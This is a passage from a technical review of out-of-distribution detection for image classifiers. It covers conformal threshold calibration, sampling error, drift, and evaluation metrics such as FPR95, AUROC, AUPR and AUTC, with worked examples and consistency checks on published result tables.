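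A low AUROC doesn't prove that features have collapsed, either. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the diffusion model on DINOv2 features scored 56.9%, close to chance, but KNN reached 86.7% with the same encoder. The features still contained evidence of the damage, but the density model failed to use it.

### Whether a simple distance is enough

KNN had a higher AUROC than the diffusion model in seven of the nine comparisons in Bhuyan's table. Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features was the best of 16 detectors for 30 of Müller and Hein's 44 models, although they didn't test a diffusion model. Ding and colleagues compared their diffusion model only with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so it hasn't been tested against the stronger version with unit-length features.

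The simple methods also take less time to set up. Järve and colleagues needed about 200 minutes on a GPU to train each CIFAR diffusion model and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200, while their single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor. A feature diffusion model need not be slow, though. Ding and colleagues trained one in about 12 minutes on a newer GPU, and it scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. Such a model is worth using if it detects more OOD inputs than a well-scaled distance, which so far it has done only with some encoders and some OOD sets.

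## Setting the threshold

A score only ranks inputs, so a detector also needs a threshold. The usual procedure takes three steps:

1. Hold out some ID inputs that play no part in training the model or testing the detector.
2. Compute their scores.
3. Use the 95th percentile of these scores as τ.

The inputs used to set the threshold must be new to the model because a model usually fits its training data too well. Serrà and colleagues found a gap between Glow's scores on training and test images. If both sets of scores were Gaussian with the same spread, a gap that large would mean that a threshold accepting 95% of the training images would accept only about 89% of the test images. Every other fitted part of the detector needs its own data too. In *ShiftGuard*, a study of misclassified rather than OOD inputs, Gogulapati (2026) divided CIFAR-10 into six parts, one each for training the classifier,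 choosing a checkpoint, locating the classes in feature space, fitting combined scores, setting thresholds and testing.

The procedure needs no OOD examples because the TPR depends only on ID inputs. For the same reason, it does not guarantee any particular FPR. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set a threshold on a toxicity score so that it would flag at most 10% of harmless online comments, and it caught 70% of the toxic ones. The 70% depended on the score and could not have been predicted from harmless comments alone.

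### A guarantee for small samples

The plain percentile is slightly too low. With 20 held-out scores, the 95th percentile is the 19th smallest, but a new ID input has only a 19/21 = 90.5% chance of scoring at or below it. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to the outputs of any model, corrects this. With n held-out scores, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

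k = ⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 1,000, this is the 951st smallest score. For n = 19, it is the largest. For n = 18, the formula asks for the 19th smallest of 18 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the detector accepts everything. The method therefore needs at least 19 scores.

A new ID input has at least a 95% chance of acceptance if it and the held-out inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The detector accepts the input if its score's rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1), or 951/1,001 ≈ 95.005% for n = 1,000. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality or the distribution of its scores.

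Unlike independent draws from the same source, successive steps of one process are usually not exchangeable. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), each step depends on earlier states and actions, so the paper calibrates its threshold on whole trajectories instead of single steps.

### The sampling error of the TPR

The 95% is an average over all the held-out samples one might have drawn. The threshold from a user's single sample has a true TPR somewhat above or below 95%. For independent scores without ties, this TPR follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose standard deviation is about √(0.95 × 0.05 / (n + 2)).

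| Held-out scores | Threshold | Standard deviation of the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 951st smallest | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 9,501st smallest | 0.2 points |

With only 19 scores, there is a 14% chance that the true TPR is below 90%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on 53 separate sets of 10,000 SVHN images. They used each set to choose a threshold, then measured that threshold's rejection rate on more than 520,000 other images. The rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts.

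Measuring the TPR on 1,000 test inputs adds a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which combines with the error in the threshold to give a total of about 1 point. A measured TPR of 94% therefore does not indicate a mistake.

Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 held-out inputs enough for most purposes, but stricter limits on false alarms require more. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a target false-alarm rate of 1% and 1,600 held-out inputs, the true rate may well exceed 1.5%.

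*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a guarantee that holds only on average does not protect someone who has drawn an unlucky sample. Raising the threshold addresses this. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 1,000 scores, that means using the 960th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 951st. The average TPR rises to 95.9%, but more OOD inputs may get through.

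All these figures assume independent inputs. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, analyze the extreme case in which held-out inputs come in clusters and all inputs in a cluster have the same score. For example, if 1,000 video frames come from 20 videos, 50 from each, the 951st smallest score is the largest of only 20 independent values. This raises the standard deviation of the TPR from 0.7 points to 4.5.

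### Rejecting inputs that score too low

A one-sided threshold accepts every input with a very low score, including smooth images under a likelihood model and inputs with vague codes under a VIB. A two-sided rule rejects both extremes. With 1,000 held-out scores, the rule can accept inputs that score above the 25th smallest and no higher than the 976th smallest. The chance of accepting an ID input is then (976 − 25)/1,001, again 95.005%. The typicality test also rejects both extremes, but it thresholds the distance from the average score. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a lower limit on the rate would reject the OOD input with a rate of 0, because no ID input had a rate below 0.32 nats.

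A two-sided rule has a more lenient upper cut-off than a one-sided rule that accepts the same share of ID inputs. Suppose ID scores follow a standard Gaussian and each rule accepts 95% of them. The one-sided threshold is then 1.64, and the two-sided limits are −1.96 and 1.96. If OOD scores have the same spread but a mean of 2, the FPR is 36% with the one-sided rule and 48% with the two-sided rule. If their mean is −2, the one-sided rule accepts practically all of them, while the two-sided rule still accepts 48%. The two-sided rule is therefore worth using if low-scoring OOD inputs are a real possibility, as they are for likelihoods of images.

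### Separate thresholds for each class

An overall TPR of 95% can hide large differences between classes. If 90% of ID inputs are shirts and 10% are boots, a threshold that rejects 2% of the shirts and 32% of the boots has a TPR of 95%.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to calibrate each group separately, which gives every group its own guarantee. This requires knowing an input's group when it arrives. The true class is unknown then, but a detector can use the threshold for the predicted class. The guarantee for boots, for example, then applies to ID inputs that the classifier labels as boots, including mislabelled shirts, rather than to all actual boots.

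With a score that measures the distance to each class, such as the Mahalanobis distance, one can guarantee that a chosen share of each true class is accepted. One sets a separate threshold for each class, for example so that 95% of its held-out members fall within it, and accepts an input that falls within the threshold of any class. At least 95% of actual boots then pass, because that many fall within the threshold for boots.

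Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more data. Dividing 1,000 held-out inputs among ten classes leaves about 100 for each, which raises the standard deviation of each TPR from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. A thousand classes would require at least 19,000 held-out inputs in total for each class to have a finite threshold. Raising the threshold for boots also admits more of the OOD inputs that the classifier labels as boots.

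### Combining scores

Rejecting an input when either of two scores is too high, as in the rate-or-entropy rule of Gondkar and colleagues, can detect more kinds of OOD input, but the false alarms from the two scores can add up. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate between them. Setting each threshold at that score's 97.5th percentile keeps the total at or below 5%, however the two scores are related. A user who trusts one score more could allow it 4% and the other 1%.

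This leaves part of the budget unused when both scores reject the same ID inputs. Bomatter and colleagues avoid this by splitting the held-out data, using one half to compute the percentiles behind SITN's combined score and the other half to set the threshold on that score. When they combined two closely related statistics, a formula that assumes independence rejected far fewer ID inputs than the budget allowed, while their method stayed close to the budget.

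For a 5% target, 5,000 held-out images and 90% confidence, their proof gives only a loose limit on the false-alarm rate, about 18%. The conformal rule gives a stronger result. The first half of the data fixes the combined score, so the second half can calibrate it like any other score. The rule then has at least a 95% chance of accepting a new ID input.

In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) combined four scores for a chest X-ray classifier: top probability, entropy, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They set each cut-off to reject 5% of 400 chest X-rays, and rejected an image if any score crossed its cut-off. An X-ray of a foot crossed every cut-off except the one for entropy.

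The combined rule rejected all 400 limb X-rays in the test and 14 of 400 chest X-rays, or 3.5%. That low false-alarm rate is probably partly due to chance, since four such cut-offs should together reject between 5% and 20% of ID inputs, and the sampling error with 400 images is about 1.5 points. The chest X-rays also came from the data used to select the model, and limbs are easy to tell from chests.

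### Testing a batch

Tests on whole batches often use p-values. The conformal p-value of an input x is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

Rejecting inputs with p ≤ 0.05 is equivalent to using the conformal threshold. Fisher's method tests a batch of m inputs by comparing −2 Σ log p_i to a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, but these all depend on the same held-out sample. If that sample's scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch is too small, and the errors accumulate. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate is 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the held-out sample, and approaches 50% as the batch grows further. When the batch is one-tenth the size of the held-out sample, their formula gives 5.8%.

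They also derive a correction. Alternatively, one can compute the batch statistic on separate held-out batches of ID inputs and apply the conformal rule to those values. This takes at least 19 batches, or 1,900 inputs if each batch has 100.

### When OOD inputs are rare

A detector can make few errors on in-distribution inputs and few on OOD inputs, yet most of the inputs it rejects can still be in-distribution. Suppose it receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. Its TPR is 95% and its FPR is 27.3%, as in the 2018 test of the rate on clothing and digits.

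| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 9,432 | 568 | 10,000 |

Only 73 of the 568 rejections (about 13%) are correct. A better score would barely help, because even with an FPR of zero, the detector would reject the same 495 ID inputs along with all 100 OOD inputs, and about 17% of its rejections would be correct. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, 62% of the original detector's rejections would be correct.

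The detector is still useful, since it lowers the OOD share of the inputs that reach the classifier from 1% to 0.29%. But anyone who reviews the rejected inputs will mostly see normal ones.

One can also limit the share of rejections that are wrong. Given a target share q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/m, and rejects the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of wrong rejections is at most q, on average over held-out samples.

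The limit is hard to meet when OOD inputs are rare. With 1,000 held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For q = 10% and 10,000 inputs, the procedure can reject inputs at that p-value only if at least 100 of them score above every held-out score. About 10 ID inputs would do so by chance, so roughly 90 of the 100 OOD inputs would also have to. A larger held-out sample allows smaller p-values and eases this requirement.

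### The costs of errors

The 95% target is a convention, and the best threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let π be the share of OOD inputs, c_R the cost of rejecting an ID input and c_A the cost of accepting an OOD input. The average cost per input is

(1 − π)(1 − TPR) c_R + π · FPR · c_A.

Suppose a higher threshold gave the same detector a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 50%. It would wrongly reject 99 ID inputs instead of 495, but accept 50 OOD inputs instead of about 27. If a wrong rejection has a weight of 1 and a wrong acceptance a weight of 10, the weighted total of errors falls from 768 to 599. If a wrong acceptance has a weight of 100, the total rises from 3,225 to 5,099. The higher threshold is better as long as a wrong acceptance has less than about 17 times the weight of a wrong rejection.

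This calculation needs estimates of π and the FPR, which cannot be obtained from ID data. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) call the threshold a safety-critical design choice. They recommend tuning it on ID data or on OOD examples not used in the final test, and using the same threshold for every OOD set. Many benchmarks instead use a separate threshold for each set.

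### Drift

A fixed threshold keeps the same TPR only while the distribution of ID scores stays the same. A new camera, another season or a different group of customers can change the scores even when the inputs are not OOD in any useful sense. Ramos and colleagues calculate the effect for scores that are the absolute values of Gaussian errors. If the standard deviation of the errors grows by 10%, a TPR of 90% falls by about three points, and a TPR of 95% falls to 92.5%.

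In the deployment example, this drift would raise the number of wrongly rejected ID inputs from 495 to about 740, and the overall rejection rate from 5.7% to 8.1%. But the rate would also reach 8.1% if the share of OOD inputs rose from 1% to 4.6% with no drift. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two, so someone has to inspect a sample of the rejected inputs. Drift towards lower scores is harder to notice, because the detector rejects fewer inputs and appears to work better.

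If the mix of ID inputs has changed in a known way and nothing else has, one can reweight the held-out scores to match the new mix. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of medical scans, with equal numbers of infants and adults in the held-out data but only 5% infants in use. If the old threshold rejects 8% of infants and 2% of adults, the TPR rises from 95% to 97.7%, so the detector is more lenient than intended. To correct this, one gives each infant's score a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9 before taking the percentile.

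When inputs drift gradually in an unknown way, one suggestion is to calibrate the threshold on a rolling window of recent inputs or to give older scores less weight. A shorter window or a steeper discount follows the drift more closely but leaves less data. If each score counts 1% less than the next newer one, the effective sample size never exceeds about 200, and the standard deviation of the true positive rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

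For OOD detection, the recent inputs must also be known to be ID. If the window includes all incoming inputs, a slow influx of OOD inputs raises the threshold until the detector accepts them. Using only the inputs that the detector accepted lowers the threshold too far, because each update cuts off the top 5% of what the previous threshold let through. The TPR falls from 95% to 90% after one update and to 57% after ten. To avoid both problems, someone has to label a random sample of all recent inputs, including rejected ones, and recalibrate on those that are ID.

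## Computing the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate and the AUROC

Suppose a VIB gives 20 ID test inputs and 10 OOD test inputs these rates, in nats:

- **ID:** 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on in steps of 0.1 up to 2.8, and one outlier at 6.0
- **OOD:** 0.5, 2.05, 2.45, 3.5, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10

Accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting 19 of the 20, so the threshold is the 19th smallest ID rate, 2.8. Three of the ten OOD inputs (0.5, 2.05 and 2.45) score at or below it, so the FPR95 is 30%.

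This threshold is the plain percentile of the test scores and serves only to evaluate the score. The conformal rule, applied to the same 20 inputs, would choose the largest rate, 6.0. A detector with that threshold would accept six of the ten OOD inputs.

For the AUROC, one counts how many ID inputs each OOD input outranks.

| OOD rate | ID inputs with a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.05 | 11 |
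| 2.45 | 15 |
| 3.5, 4, 5 | 19 each |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 20 each |

The total is 163 out of 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, so the AUROC is 81.5%. No two scores are equal here, so the rule for ties doesn't matter.

The same count gives the area under the ROC curve. As the threshold rises from zero, each ID input it passes moves the curve up by 1/20, and each OOD input moves it right by 1/10. The area under each step to the right is 1/10 times the share of ID inputs already accepted, and these areas add up to 163/200. Sameni (2025) proves the general case in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*.

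### Which class is positive

Now suppose someone evaluates the same 30 scores with OOD inputs as the positive class. The "true positive rate" is then the share of OOD inputs rejected, and the "false positive rate" is the share of ID inputs rejected. Rejecting nine of the ten OOD inputs gives a true positive rate of only 90%, so the detector must also reject the tenth, which scores 0.5. Any threshold that does so also rejects every ID input. The "FPR95" is therefore 100%, while the AUROC is still 81.5%.

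Some measures have an exact equivalent in the other convention:

| OOD inputs positive | ID inputs positive | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 5% FPR | 1 − FPR95 | 70% |
| False negative rate at 95% true negative rate | FPR95 | 30% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 1 − TPR at 5% FPR | 100% |

No formula converts the 30% into the 100%, because they describe different points on the ROC curve. The only fixed relation between the two values is that if either is 5% or less, so is the other.

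If OOD inputs are the positive class, the threshold for a 95% true positive rate depends on the OOD scores, so it changes with the OOD set and a user can't choose it from ID data alone.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers mix the two conventions and that some don't state which they use. They simulated a detector with an AUROC of 84.7% whose error rate was 46% under one convention and 80% under the other.

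Benchmarks and software also differ in which inputs they treat as positive. ID inputs are positive in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), and *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark. But the benchmark's next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), treats OOD inputs as positive. Järve and colleagues took their OOD sets from OpenOOD, so they may have computed their FPR95s with OOD inputs as positive.

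The pytorch-ood library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* cites Liang and colleagues for FPR95 but labels OOD inputs as positive, so it would return 100% for the example above. The detectors library labels ID inputs as positive instead.

A paper may state which class is positive and still define its FPR the other way. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs positive but defines its FPR at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which treats ID inputs as positive. A paper can avoid the ambiguity by describing the metric as "the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs".

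This kind of mix-up could explain why Lee and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 67.5% and Erdil and colleagues reported 25.8% for the same networks. A single ROC curve can give 67.5% under one convention and 25.8% under the other, provided its AUROC is between about 77% and 96%.

### How FPR95 limits the AUROC

If the FPR95 is f, the ROC curve passes through the point with an FPR of f and a TPR of 0.95. Since the curve never falls, the TPR is between 0 and 0.95 to the left of that point and between 0.95 and 1 to the right.

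The smallest possible area comes from a curve that stays at 0 until f and then at 0.95, which gives 0.95(1 − f). The largest comes from a curve that is at 0.95 until f and then at 1, which gives 0.95f + (1 − f) = 1 − 0.05f. Therefore

0.95(1 − FPR95) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 0.05·FPR95.

Sameni derives the same limits for any point on the curve. In the worked example, an FPR95 of 30% is consistent with any AUROC from 66.5% to 98.5%, which is too wide a range to estimate AUROC precisely. The limits are more useful when FPR95 is low, because a low FPR95 implies a high AUROC.

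They can also expose errors in published tables. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops this kind of check for other measures, testing whether the described experiment could have produced the printed scores, allowing for rounding. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) runs such tests. A failed test proves that the numbers or the description are wrong, but passing doesn't prove that they are right.

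Four of the 16 rows in Fischer's detection table fail. The figures are percentages.

| Model and OOD set | FPR95 | Lowest possible AUROC | Printed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEB₀, mirrored top to bottom | 0.0 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| CEB₀, MNIST digits | 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| VIB₀, MNIST digits | 12.3 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| VIB₀, mirrored top to bottom | 17.3 | 78.6 | 52.7 |

No ROC curve can produce any of these pairs, and rounding can't explain them. The closest case is CEB₀ on digits. Before rounding, its FPR95 could have been just under 0.15%, which would still require an AUROC of at least 94.86%, but its AUROC could have been no more than 94.45%.

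Fischer trained four networks of each type, so the figures may be averages, but averaging wouldn't explain these pairs. The lower limit is a straight line in FPR95, so if every network satisfies it, the average FPR95 and average AUROC do too. Confusion over which class is positive wouldn't explain them either, because the same limits hold with OOD inputs as the positive class. The pairs could arise if the two columns came from different networks, or if one column were a mean and the other a median. Fischer gives no cause, so the check shows only that the two columns are inconsistent with each other.

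### Precision and class balance

Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that really are positive. If π is the share of positives in the test set, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

AUPR-In treats ID inputs as positive and AUPR-Out treats OOD inputs as positive. The two values usually differ, so a paper needs to specify which one it reports.

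In the worked example, AUPR-Out is the average of the precision at each OOD input, going down the list from the highest rate. The first four inputs are all OOD, so the precision is 1 at each. The ID input at 6.0 comes next, so the precision at the next three OOD inputs is 5/6, 6/7 and 7/8. At the last three it is 8/13, 9/18 and 10/30. The average is 80.1%. Doing the same for the ID inputs, starting from the lowest rate, gives an AUPR-In of 82.8%.

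If the test set contained ten copies of every ID input, FPR95 and AUROC would stay the same, but AUPR-Out would fall to 54.0%. AUPR is therefore informative when the test set has the same proportion of OOD inputs as real use, and misleading otherwise. AUPRs from test sets with different proportions aren't comparable.

The value for random guessing is π, and the lowest possible value depends on π too. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, consider the worst ranking, which puts every negative ahead of every positive. By the time recall reaches r, the detector has labelled all the negatives as positive, so precision is πr / (1 − π + πr). The area under this curve is

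AUPR_min = 1 + (1 − π) log(1 − π) / π.

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the minimum AUPR (AUPR_min) is 1 − log 2, or 30.7%, which is the score of a detector that ranks every negative above every positive. Boyd and colleagues point out that raising the share of positives from 1% to 50% increases this minimum by about 0.3. They propose subtracting AUPR_min from the AUPR and dividing by 1 − AUPR_min, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes only part of the dependence on class balance.

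### What the AUPRs reveal about two tables

For balanced classes, a high AUPR-In also requires a high AUROC. At a TPR of t and an FPR of φ, precision falls short of 1 by φ/(t + φ), which is at least φ/2 because t + φ can't exceed 2. Averaging over all values of t gives

AUROC ≥ 2·AUPR-In − 1.

Fischer's digit and mirrored-image sets are each the same size as the ID test set, so this limit applies. For CEB₀ on the mirrored images, the printed AUPR-In of 100.0% requires an AUROC of at least 99.9% after rounding, but the printed AUROC is 90.7%. For VIB₀ on the same images, the AUPR-In of 91.3% requires an AUROC of about 82.6%, but the printed AUROC is 52.7%. The FPR95s and the AUPR-Ins both imply higher AUROCs than those printed, so the error is most likely in the AUROC column.

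The 2018 study by Alemi and colleagues has a different problem. These are its results for the VIB's rate, in per cent:

| OOD set | AUROC | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 97.6 | 30.9 |
| MNIST digits | 92.7 | 31.4 |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 89.7 | 32.0 |
| Mirrored left to right | 68.7 | 39.3 |

In the study, AUPR-Out rises as AUROC falls. The best detector, the temperature-scaled baseline on noise, has an AUROC of 99.2% but an AUPR-Out of 30.7%, exactly the value for a completely reversed ranking. An AUROC of 99.2% means that only 0.8% of the pairs of ID and noise images are in the wrong order. Even if all of those pairs came from a few ID images that scored above every noise image, AUPR-Out would be about 96%.

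Every AUROC in the OOD tests is above 60%, but no AUPR-Out exceeds 43.7%, even though random guessing would give 50%. The most likely explanation is a sign error. If the calculation made OOD images the positive class but still ranked the most normal images first, a good detector would get the AUPR-Out of a reversed one.

The study's error-detection results fit the same explanation. The baseline misclassified 7.1% of the test images, so guessing would give an AUPR-Out of 7.1% and a reversed ranking would give about 3.6%. The printed figures are between 3.8% and 4.3%.

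This is an inference from the printed numbers, and Alemi and colleagues don't comment on the pattern. If it is right, a higher AUPR-Out in these tables means a worse detector. They credit the joint likelihood p(y,z|x) with a good AUPR-Out on the mirrored sets, but it had the lowest AUROC of the eight scores on both sets. The FPR95 and AUROC columns pass the consistency check above, so the earlier conclusions about the rate don't depend on this error.

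### When FPR95 and AUROC disagree

If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, both FPR95 and AUROC favour it. The two measures can disagree only if the curves cross. On the upside-down clothes in the 2018 study, for example, the information rate had the better FPR95 but the scaled baseline had the better AUROC. The information rate is the better choice for a user who wants to accept 95% of ID inputs, although the baseline must be better at some other acceptance levels.

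Liang and colleagues report a much larger disagreement between the two metrics when using the top softmax probability of a network trained on CIFAR-100 to detect Gaussian noise. The AUROC was 84.3%, but the FPR95 was 99.2%, worse than the 95% expected from random guessing.

This can happen when the OOD scores are tightly clustered. Suppose every noise image gets almost the same score, and 84% of ID images score lower. The AUROC is then 84%. A threshold at the 95th percentile of ID scores accepts all the noise. A threshold at the 80th percentile rejects all of it, but also rejects a fifth of ID images.

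FPR95 can also change a lot when the AUROC changes only moderately. Liang and colleagues' own method, ODIN, applies a temperature to the softmax and nudges each image to raise its top probability. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. In the convention used here, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| OOD set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 99.1 | 4.3 |
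| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9 | 11.4 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 50.9 |

The detector accepts half of the SVHN images, although its AUROC on SVHN is nearly as high as on the other two sets.

FPR95 is a better guide than the AUROC for a detector that will accept about 95% of ID inputs, because it measures the false positive rate at that threshold. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, and *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* criticises it for counting parts of the curve where the error rates are unacceptably high. If the detector will accept 99% of ID inputs, one should report the FPR at 99% TPR, since neither FPR95 nor the AUROC determines it.

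The AUROC is more useful than the FPR95 for comparing scores before anyone has chosen an acceptance rate, and for finding a reversed ranking. An FPR95 close to 100% could come from a reversed score, a useless one, or a clustered one like the noise example, whereas an AUROC of 8% means the ranking is mostly backwards.

Some papers add a "detection error", which also has two definitions. Liang and colleagues average the two error rates at 95% TPR, which gives 2.5% plus half the FPR95 and so adds no information beyond the FPR95. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, instead take the lowest average over all thresholds. This is the error rate at the best threshold when in-distribution and OOD inputs are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, but finding that threshold requires OOD data.

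### Confidence intervals

A measured FPR95 varies with the OOD inputs in the test set. For a fixed threshold and n independent OOD inputs, its standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is 14.5 percentage points in the worked example. With so few inputs, the Wilson interval, here 11% to 60%, is more reliable than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

The threshold adds a second source of error, because it too comes from a sample. With m ID inputs, the variance of the measured FPR95 is approximately

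f(1 − f)/n + λ² · 0.05 · 0.95/m,

where λ is the density of OOD scores at the threshold divided by the density of ID scores there. If λ is 4, an error of one point in the TPR causes an error of about four points in the FPR. The second term drops out if the aim is to measure the FPR of one particular threshold that a user has already fixed.

For the AUROC, the pairs are not independent, since each input appears in many of them. One therefore works with inputs instead of pairs. Let U be the share of ID inputs that an OOD input outranks, and V the share of OOD inputs that outrank an ID input. The variance of the AUROC is approximately

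Var(U)/n + Var(V)/m.

In the worked example, the U values are 0, 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 (three times) and 1 (four times). The V values are 0.9 (eleven times), 0.8 (four times), 0.7 (four times) and 0.4. The standard error is 10.6 points, so a 95% interval would run from 61% to above 100%, which shows how rough the approximation is with ten OOD inputs.

Realistic test sets give much narrower intervals. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet detectors on 45,000 ID images and several OOD sets, of which NINCO has 5,879 images. Suppose that ID scores follow a standard Gaussian and OOD scores have the same spread but a mean of 2, as in the earlier comparison of one-sided and two-sided thresholds. The 95% intervals are then:

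| ID inputs | OOD inputs | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 5,879 | 36.1% ± 1.4 | 92.1% ± 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 5,879 | 36.1% ± 5.1 | 92.1% ± 0.9 |

With only 1,000 ID inputs, most of the uncertainty in FPR95 comes from the threshold, so a larger OOD set would barely reduce that uncertainty. The AUROC is more precise in both cases because it uses the whole ranking.

To compare two detectors on the same test inputs, one should compute a confidence interval for the difference between their results. The bootstrap does this by resampling the ID and OOD inputs separately, with replacement, and recomputing both detectors' results on each resampled test set. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is less sensitive, because the same inputs are often difficult for both detectors.

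These intervals measure only the variation from the choice of test inputs, and their formulas assume that the inputs are independent. They don't include the variation between training runs, which can be larger, as it was for the VIB trained on CIFAR-10.

### The area under the threshold curve

FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves almost none. With almost no gap, a slightly misplaced threshold can cause many errors. DeVries and Taylor observe that small changes in the threshold can widely change the quality of a detector.

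Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure this. It requires scores between 0 and 1, and is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted against the threshold. A detector that scores every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, the best possible value, and a random detector has an AUTC of 0.5. In their simulations, two detectors with an AUROC of 100% had AUTCs of 5.2% and 42.7%.

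The formula turns out to be very simple. The area under the first curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the second is 1 minus the mean OOD score. Hence

AUTC = ½[1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)].

So AUTC depends only on the distance between the two means, and doesn't directly measure how much the scores overlap. In a test on TinyImageNet, SNGP, a network with spectral normalisation and a Gaussian-process output layer, had a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, at 26.4% against 33.6%. But its FPR95 was worse, at 14.1% against 4.3%, and its AUROC was lower.

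Humblot-Renaux and colleagues name several limitations of their metric, AUTC. It rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score should be a well-calibrated probability that the input is OOD. It is a plain average of two areas and so gives both kinds of error equal weight, so they recommend reporting the areas separately or weighting them by how serious each kind of error is. Transforming the scores also changes AUTC, even if their order stays the same. Because AUTC covers all thresholds, they say it should accompany the error rates at a specific threshold.

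The AUTC's sensitivity to transformations is a serious problem for rates and likelihoods, which have no natural range from 0 to 1. pytorch-ood rescales the scores so that the lowest in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With this rescaling, the worked example has an AUTC of 34.0%. Taking the logarithm of every rate before rescaling would make it 38.1%. Raising the OOD input at 10 nats to 100 nats would make it easier to detect and leave FPR95 and AUROC unchanged. But the rescaling would squeeze all the other scores together near 0, and the AUTC would worsen to 43.9%.

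## Detectors that reject or accept everything

A detector that ignores its input can still do well on some of these measures. The table shows four such detectors. One accepts everything, another rejects everything, and the other two threshold a score, either a random number or the same constant for every input, at the 95th percentile of the ID scores.

The results are percentages for large test sets. Where the mix of inputs matters, the value before the slash is for data that are 99% ID, and the value after it is for balanced data. Accuracy is the share of all inputs, ID and OOD, that the detector classifies correctly. The last four rows require a score to rank inputs, so accept-all and reject-all use their decisions as scores (0 for accept, 1 for reject).

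| Measure | Accept all | Reject all | Random score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| TPR | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99 / 50 | 1 / 50 | 94.1 / 50 | 99 / 50 |
| AUPR-In | 99 / 50 | 99 / 50 | 99 / 50 | 99 / 50 |
| AUPR-Out | 1 / 50 | 1 / 50 | 1 / 50 | 1 / 50 |
| FPR95 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| AUROC | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

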